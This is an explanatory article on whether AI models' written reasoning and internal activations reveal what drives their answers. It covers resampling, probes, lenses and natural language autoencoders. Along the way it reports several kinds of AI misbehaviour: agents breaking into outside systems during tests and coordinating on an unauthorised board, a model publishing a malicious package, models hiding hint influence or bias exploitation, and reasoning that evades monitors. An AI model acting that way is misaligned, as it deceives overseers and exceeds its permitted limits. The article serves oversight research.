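D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model would answer "no" half the time without a sentence and 90 per cent of the time with it, the sentence's importance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. T must be unlike S because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a replacement would not show the effect of removing S. The method takes a lot of computation, as a chain of 144 sentences can require 14,400 continuations.

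The two tests ranked the sentences differently. Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer at once, but when it could finish reasoning, the most important sentences were those in which it made a plan or doubted an earlier step. A likely reason is that the plan largely determines the calculations that follow, so replacing one calculation changes little.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. It reached 19 about 20 to 30 sentences later. A reader would probably credit that later arithmetic for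 the answer, and the test of forcing the model to answer immediately also failed to identify sentence 13 as important.

### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also averaged each head's attention over pairs of sentences at least four apart, and found heads that concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67), and switching them off lowered accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads. The 16 most concentrated heads mostly favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads also had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

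In a third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the base-16 example, blocking linked sentence 12, which begins a recheck of the model's answer of 20, to a later sentence that states the conflict with 19 and another that explains the mistake.

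Blocking and resampling agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 chains, but their average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention from receiver heads had a correlation of 0.22 with the resampling effects. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Still, two investigators using different methods could easily name different sentences as the cause. Blocking also makes the model process something unlike its training data. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle conclusions the model could reach by several independent routes, as with the payslip and the tax form.

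### How answer tokens read the reasoning

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied the moment when a model has finished reasoning and writes its answer. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and a set of school mathematics problems. For each answer token i, they calculated the centre of its attention to the reasoning:

yᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ P̃ᵢⱼ

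where tⱼ is the position of reasoning token j on a scale from 0 to 1, and P̃ᵢⱼ is the share of the attention that goes to it. If half the attention goes to position 0.2 and half to 0.6, the centre is 0.4.

In correct solutions, the centre usually moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed, and attention kept returning to key steps such as constraints and conclusions. Three people judged 200 solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model and disagreed on three. Among the rest, they found this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

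The pattern may accompany correct answers without causing them. An easy problem, for example, could produce both tidy reasoning and a correct answer. Chen and colleagues also steered the models towards orderly reading by adding a vector to the models' activations, and accuracy rose by up to 2.6 per cent. But they derived the vector by comparing correct, orderly solutions with incorrect, disorderly ones, and the method changes activations during both the reasoning and the answer. The gain could therefore come from anything that distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones.

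### Counting with and without a written list

A much simpler task gives stronger evidence that models use their reasoning. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records, each with a city and a score, through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They asked 12 groups of open models to count the records, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, depending on the group. Without it, median accuracy on the shortest texts fell from 100 per cent for 3 records to 30 per cent for 10 and zero for 20.

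The researchers then examined Qwen3-8B and the small Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Without reasoning, the relevant heads spread their attention over many records when the model was about to answer. With reasoning, the model listed the records one by one, and before each item certain heads attended mainly to the next record. Switching off these heads raised the rate of failing to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 points in Qwen and 6.7 in Gemma.

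Next, they let each model finish its list, then erased its internal vectors for the records in the original text. Accuracy stayed at 97 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma. When they erased the vectors for the written reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 1 and 15 per cent respectively. By then the models depended on the written reasoning and no longer needed the records. An investigator who tried to attribute the final number directly to the document could therefore find almost no connection.

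Even so, the written text didn't fully determine what the models did next. In lists without numbers, the researchers replaced one item's internal vectors with those of the next item. The text still showed the earlier item as the latest one, but Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, as if it had already listed it, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers put an item's own vectors back as a control, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so in two trials. The vectors carry both the count and the content of the record, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two guided the models. It does show that the models usually followed their vectors when these conflicted with the text, which is the only part a reader sees.

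Errors can also accumulate in a written list. If the model misses each record with probability γ, independently of the others, its chance of getting all N records right is about (1 − γ)ᴺ. For 20 records and a 2 per cent chance of missing each one, that is about 67 per cent.

Written reasoning is easier to check when a model is counting, because the steps are obvious and a person can compare every item with the text. A loan decision has no fixed set of required steps, and the model could reach it in many ways.

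### Text that helps without its meaning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes other experiments which suggest that a chain of thought can improve answers even if its content is wrong or absent. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and the model performed no worse on a formal task. Researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. A group from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied open reasoning models and found that 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

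Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the written tokens make it easier for the model to retrieve a plausible answer from patterns in its training data, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. On this view, the tokens can help even when they don't describe a reasoning process.

This result can be reconciled with the counting study, in which accuracy collapsed without the reasoning, if models use the meaning of some steps and not others. The model needs the information in the list of records to calculate the total, while a long mathematical solution may contain repeated checks that can be removed without harm. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that chains of thought are either meaningful or meaningless.

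Researchers dispute how far the negative results apply to the strongest models. In a 2025 Apple paper, reasoning models failed completely on harder puzzles, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. All the researchers interviewed accepted that results from small open models might not apply to the strongest ones. But Bubeck's objection concerns whether models get the right answers. Better accuracy doesn't show that a model's written reasoning is complete, because a model can be right every time and still leave out important causes of its answers.

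### The hint experiments of 2025

In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning omits causes of their answers. They planted a known cause, much as researchers do to test attribution methods, by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their chains of thought, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the study.

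In experiments like this, the disclosure rate is the share of hint-driven answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 20 per cent. Answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed without the hint, and a careful estimate has to allow for that.

The hint determined the answer, so reasoning that omits it gives the reader the wrong cause. This is a stronger result than an incomplete explanation would be in ordinary use. However, the setting was artificial and following a hint takes no work, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could leave a difficult calculation that it needs out of its written reasoning.

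Training alone may not correct the problem. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models a reason to write faithful reasoning. If training rewards only correct answers, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning omits a cause of that answer.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less

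OpenAI now runs tests of this kind on its own models before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability, meaning how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. In some tests, OpenAI adds something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the addition influenced the answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took, or predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

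The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models were not told to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning. Astra sometimes writes almost none, and it often omits or weakens the evidence that the monitor needs. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

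The gap remained in two other environments, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions that included a patient's opinion. The material OpenAI added shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but the reasoning in each run contained what looked like an independent justification.

Such an influence is hard to find by reading the model's reasoning. Suppose a loan officer's note saying "good customer" raises the approval rate from 40 to 70 per cent, and the model always justifies approval by the payslips. If the note never turns an approval into a refusal, about 40 of every 70 approvals would have happened without it. A reader couldn't identify the other 30, because the model justifies all 70 the same way. The investigator has to compare many runs with and without the note.

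On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning revealed less, so an investigator who reads only the reasoning could miss a disclosure in the answer. With access to only the actions and final output, the monitor scored higher on Astra than on Sol. With access to everything, it generally scored lower on Astra.

The monitor's own mistakes account for part of the measured difference. In one environment, most of the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed by hand were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the correct labels. In another, the monitor mistook shortcuts in Sol's reasoning for cheating, although Sol later removed them. The scores are therefore only an approximate measure of how much the reasoning omits.

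Astra can also do more without any written reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can manage this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI had no plans to let users turn reasoning off altogether, but the result still matters for ordinary use because a model that needs fewer written steps can leave more of them out.

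OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, cautions that its findings on monitoring come largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, but this doesn't account for the omissions above. The company also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol, so less informative reasoning needn't mean worse behaviour, though it leaves outsiders with less evidence about that behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the results, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki: "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

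Anthropic's newest models may not always write it down when they suspect they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's readouts of internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. That figure doesn't show how often the model also wrote the thought down.

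### Explaining the record of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their cybersecurity skills. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

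Those findings concern what the agents did, and anyone with the log can establish them with some confidence by counting the messages and checking which agents took part. METR was more tentative about motive, finding that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent's written reasoning can support this interpretation, but the agent may omit a cause or give a reason that didn't affect what it did.

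OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own tests of Astra. A monitor read Astra's reasoning to judge whether thoughts about oversight had shaped its behaviour, and the company calls this judgement "necessarily not causal". The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem when it tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises. Astra often wrote that its environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how far this influenced its actions.

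In principle, an investigator could test a motive by changing a message and letting the agents continue. But applying the method of *Thought Anchors* to 70,000 messages would take seven million continuations, many with hundreds of agents acting at once. For a record of this size, investigators can realistically test only a few important turning points and have to rely on the text for the rest.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

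Incomplete reasoning can still be useful evidence. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning generally made them more accurate. The reasoning is especially useful when the actions are ambiguous, such as when a model does badly on a task and may have either lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

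Reasoning can also reveal what the final output conceals. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more likely than other Claude models to continue an attempt to compromise research when researchers started it partway through one. The final version tested did so in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output was also much more likely to conflict with its reasoning.

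Written reasoning is most useful as an explanation when the model can't do the task without it. If a model can't count 20 records without listing them, a correct total is good evidence that it relied on the list. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. So for difficult tasks, readers have some assurance that the written reasoning includes the main steps.

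Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee readable steps, because the experiment with dots suggests that a model may need to write something even if what it writes is meaningless. Fewer tasks also require writing as models improve. Astra might not need to write out its steps on a task where GPT-5.6 Sol did.

A hard task makes a model write out the steps it needs, but not everything that influenced them. If a bank uses a model to compare 60 payslips with a complicated income rule, the model may need pages of reasoning, yet the applicant's postcode could sway it without being mentioned. The bank could read a long, accurate calculation and still not learn why the model resolved one unclear payment against the applicant.

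Outsiders usually can't read the original reasoning of the strongest models. OpenAI has withheld raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, the company published a summary of its reasoning that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. If a cause is missing from such a summary, the model may have omitted it, or the people and software that prepared the summary may have. A bank that receives only a summary can't tell which, and it can't resample the original sentences because it doesn't have them.

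## Reading internal states that the model does not write down

If a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer, the vectors inside the model may still contain evidence of it. An activation readout translates such a vector into labels or words. In the loan case, a researcher with access to the model could check whether the residual stream vector just before the refusal encodes the applicant's postcode. Some readouts give a single number, while others give a whole paragraph, which is much harder to check.

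### Linear probes

The simplest readout is a linear probe, a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about a vector h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a direction, b sets the threshold, and σ is the logistic function. To build a postcode probe, the researcher runs the model on many files, half of them from one district, and records the vector h at the same point in each. The researcher then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for files from that district and close to 0 for the others. If w·h is 3 and b is −1 for a new file, p is 0.88. The "foreground" classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on image patches was a probe of this kind.

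A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every token, but it needs labelled examples and detects only what it was trained to detect. A model can also hold information without using it, so detecting the postcode doesn't show that the postcode influenced the decision. To test that, the researcher has to move the vector along w and see whether the answer changes.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't need labelled examples. It lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of a final-layer vector changes when an entry of an earlier vector changes slightly. They average it for each layer ℓ:

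J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into scores for tokens. Averaging matters because a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever it is doing with the concept there. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last, which works well in late layers and badly in early ones.

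In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output.

The researchers also changed the vectors. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials. They then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59 per cent of trials, although it held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, while swapping the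 remainder worked in 5 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues call this small part the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its activity widely available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

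The lens can miss a concept that affects the model's output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model's prediction was in the correct tense. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. A postcode could likewise influence a loan decision without appearing in the lens. A concept may also appear without influencing the output, since telling a model to ignore a concept made it appear more often than not mentioning it. The lens can only show concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

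Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement from October 2026, the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so they sort the vectors at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine them with learned weights:

J⁺⁺ = Σ_c w_c J_c

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the original method, but they present the work as preliminary. It still produces one matrix per layer and has the same restriction to single tokens.

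### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes several sentences about a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had no correct descriptions to train on, since nobody knows everything that a vector encodes. They trained on a round trip instead:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its vector h at one position and layer.
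2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a token and writes a description z.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

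Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an internal vector as input. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts, which brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, even if the text is false, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The finished NLAs show little sign of such a code, because paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

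False details are a bigger problem. Suppose a vector mainly encodes that an income is modest, and the description gives it as 1,850 euros when the figure in the file is 1,900. The reconstructor may produce almost the same vector either way, so training hardly penalises the mistake. In a real example, the NLA's description of a vector from a text about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

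Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, which is direct evidence that lower error doesn't make the descriptions more truthful. They advise readers to trust general themes over details, and to trust claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

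These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. There is no comparable text for checking claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer something from the vector that the target model never worked out.

### Tests against known answers

The researchers tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could anticipate what a vector should encode. The descriptions became more informative over training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the score for Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training helps but not that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

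An auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to showing that. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without them won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

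This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. When they could search the documents in which the biases were planted, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This change was reasonable but tends to favour methods that produce such evidence.

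### Case studies on Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some examples in the training data paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and later found such examples there. This is a strong check because the faulty examples exist independently of the NLA descriptions.

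In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph also showed that the earlier answer influenced the response more than the tool's result did.

The researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA produced a description in which the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's own vector. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

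They used the same technique when a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this suggests that the description had captured something the choice depended on. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

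### Internal evidence in the incident assessments

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic concluded at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning.

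In September, Anthropic revised that conclusion in a longer assessment that also disclosed a fourth incident. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

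Anthropic used NLAs and the T-lens to look for signs of doubt that the model did not write down. The T-lens measures how closely a vector resembles the average vector that precedes a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" appeared in the T-lens results at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Of 234 actions for which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 had NLA descriptions indicating that the environment was real. But "real" is ambiguous, since one description mentioned a real Stripe checkout page, which could mean only that the page had loaded properly.

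Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it was doing harm. In 103 of the 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising. One innocent explanation, according to Anthropic, is that the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the same signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers. There was no reliable signal in answers where the model recognised real targets and stopped.

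Anthropic considers the internal evidence by itself only "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The company trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The experiments that changed what the model saw were more informative. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output alone, they judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident clearly did so in only about 1 per cent of cases. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reasoning that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still acted outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time, with or without the evidence. So the model's written doubts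 had little effect on its behaviour at that point. It is still unknown whether the model had other doubts that it never wrote down. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Choosing where to look in a long input

Each of these readouts covers one position at one layer. At 100 words per position, readouts for 100,000 positions would total 10 million words, which would take a person about 670 hours to read at 250 words a minute. NLAs write about 500 tokens per vector, or 50 million tokens for a single layer of the same input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens takes much less compute, but ten words per position at each of 25 layers would still total 25 million words.

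Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine. To measure whether Opus 4.6 internally registered that it was being tested, they drew 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any of those tokens indicated that it had. They counted 16 per cent of responses on a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote down such a suspicion there, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary use. The percentage generally fell, as it should, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They consider these percentages suitable for comparisons, but not as estimates of how often the model believed it was being tested.

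Random sampling can miss a short passage. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected test awareness less often than it appeared in the written reasoning, partly because the suspicion took up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If the relevant passage makes up 1 per cent of a response, 50 random tokens miss it 61 per cent of the time. If it is 20 tokens out of 100,000, they miss it 99 per cent of the time. Sampling more tokens brings more false alarms. If one description in 1,000 is a false alarm, 50 samples would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses and 1,000 samples about 63 per cent.

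Investigators can also choose which positions to read, such as the line break before a rhyme or the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the auditing game's hidden motive appeared most often. The layer matters too. In that game, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea behind them. For the loan file, an investigator could remove passages to find the pages that matter, as with tracing, and then read only the vectors on those pages and at the answer. But if the income rule comes after page 212, the vectors on page 212 can't show how the model applied it, because the causal mask blocks information from later text.

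Very little of this work involves images. Gurnee and colleagues show one readout in which Sonnet 4.5 recognises a picture of a face. The J-lens can therefore give sensible words for an image, but a single example doesn't show how often it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained and tested their NLAs on text. A verbaliser trained only on text might describe the vector of a scanned payslip in fluent words that have little to do with the page. Probes have the best support for images, since Liu and colleagues tested theirs directly on image vectors, though only in small open models.

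### Full understanding or practical use

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. The older aim is to break a model down into mechanisms until people understand how it computes its outputs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this aim. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

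The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. This result was useful even though the researchers didn't understand how the model recognises a test. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also discusses the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had already given up hope of complete reverse-engineering by July 2025, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that month that partial understanding could help if combined with other methods.

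DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little from those scores about whether the autoencoders were useful. NLAs call for the same caution, because their reconstruction scores rose while their rate of false claims stayed the same. The auditing game is a better guide to the value of NLAs because it tests whether someone can use them to find something out.

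Anthropic's researchers also defend NLAs as a practical way to generate hypotheses, which they recommend checking by other means, such as attribution graphs. They think models that translate between activations and language could become a main tool for interpretability. But they acknowledge that an NLA can't show which part of a vector led to a description, or what algorithm the model is running.

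That gap is the best argument for the older aim. A readout might show that a vector contains both the postcode and the income, but to predict what would happen with a different postcode, a bank needs to know how the model combines them. Readouts in words may also miss what a model can't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. Critics of the pragmatic approach add that proxy tasks reward whatever beats simpler methods today, and that researchers often can't predict what a fundamental discovery will be useful for.

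The disagreement depends partly on how much time is available. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed, but considers near-complete reverse-engineering still far out of reach, while developers have to decide now whether to release a model. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* falls between the two aims. It proposes a variant of the NLA that would describe what a group of layers changed, based on the difference between the vectors entering and leaving it. Researchers would still have to test separately whether the description was true.

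## Where text and images are combined inside a model

The income rule in the loan file is text, but the March payslip is a scanned image. To apply the rule, the model has to compare a number in the image with a number in the text. Researchers use "fusion" to mean combining information from several modalities in one computation.

A model fuses text and images when it computes something that depends on both. For example, if an image of a payslip shows an income of 1,900 euros, the loan should be refused if the text sets a minimum income of 2,000 euros and approved if it sets a minimum of 1,800, so the model needs both to decide. Placing image and text tokens in the same input doesn't guarantee fusion. The model could receive the payslip and still refuse the loan because of the wording of a letter. Even if an attention head copies information from the payslip to the end of the input, that information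 may only duplicate the text of a tax form.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition gives this distinction a measure. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. The decomposition splits what an image V and a text L together reveal about an answer Y into four parts, none of them negative:

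I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is redundant information, which either source supplies alone. U_V comes only from the image and U_L only from the text. S is synergy, which is available only when the two sources are taken together. Each source alone supplies its own unique part and the redundant part:

I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(L; Y) = R + U_L

Suppose a car in a photograph is equally likely to be red or blue, the caption names the colour, and the model has to report it. The photograph and the caption each supply 1 bit alone, and together they still supply only 1 bit. Since the photograph's share, R + U_V, already equals that total, U_L and S must be 0. The same argument applied to the caption shows that U_V is 0, so all the information is redundant.

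Now suppose there is no caption, and the user asks either "Is the car red?" or "Is the car blue?" with equal probability. Someone who sees only the photograph or only the question can't tell whether the answer is yes or no, so R, U_V and U_L are all 0. The photograph and question together determine the answer, so S is 1. This is the exclusive-or of two independent bits, where the answer depends only on whether the bits match.

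These two results follow from the equations alone, but most cases need an extra rule, because there are three equations for four unknowns. The simplest rule sets R to the smaller of I(V; Y) and I(L; Y), which can give odd results. Suppose the answer has two independent one-bit parts, one shown only in the photograph and one stated only in the text. We would expect one bit of image-only and one bit of text-only information, but the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule that gives the expected split. Under this rule, image-only information is the least information about the answer that the image could add to the text, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relation to the answer.

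### A measurement that finds little synergy

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied the decomposition to every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, two open models with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used six kinds of question about photographs, with at least 900 examples of each, and kept only questions that the models answered correctly. At each layer they averaged the vectors at the image positions into one vector and those at the question positions into another. They compressed these vectors, transformed them to follow a normal distribution approximately, and calculated the information from correlations. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the formula is

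I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

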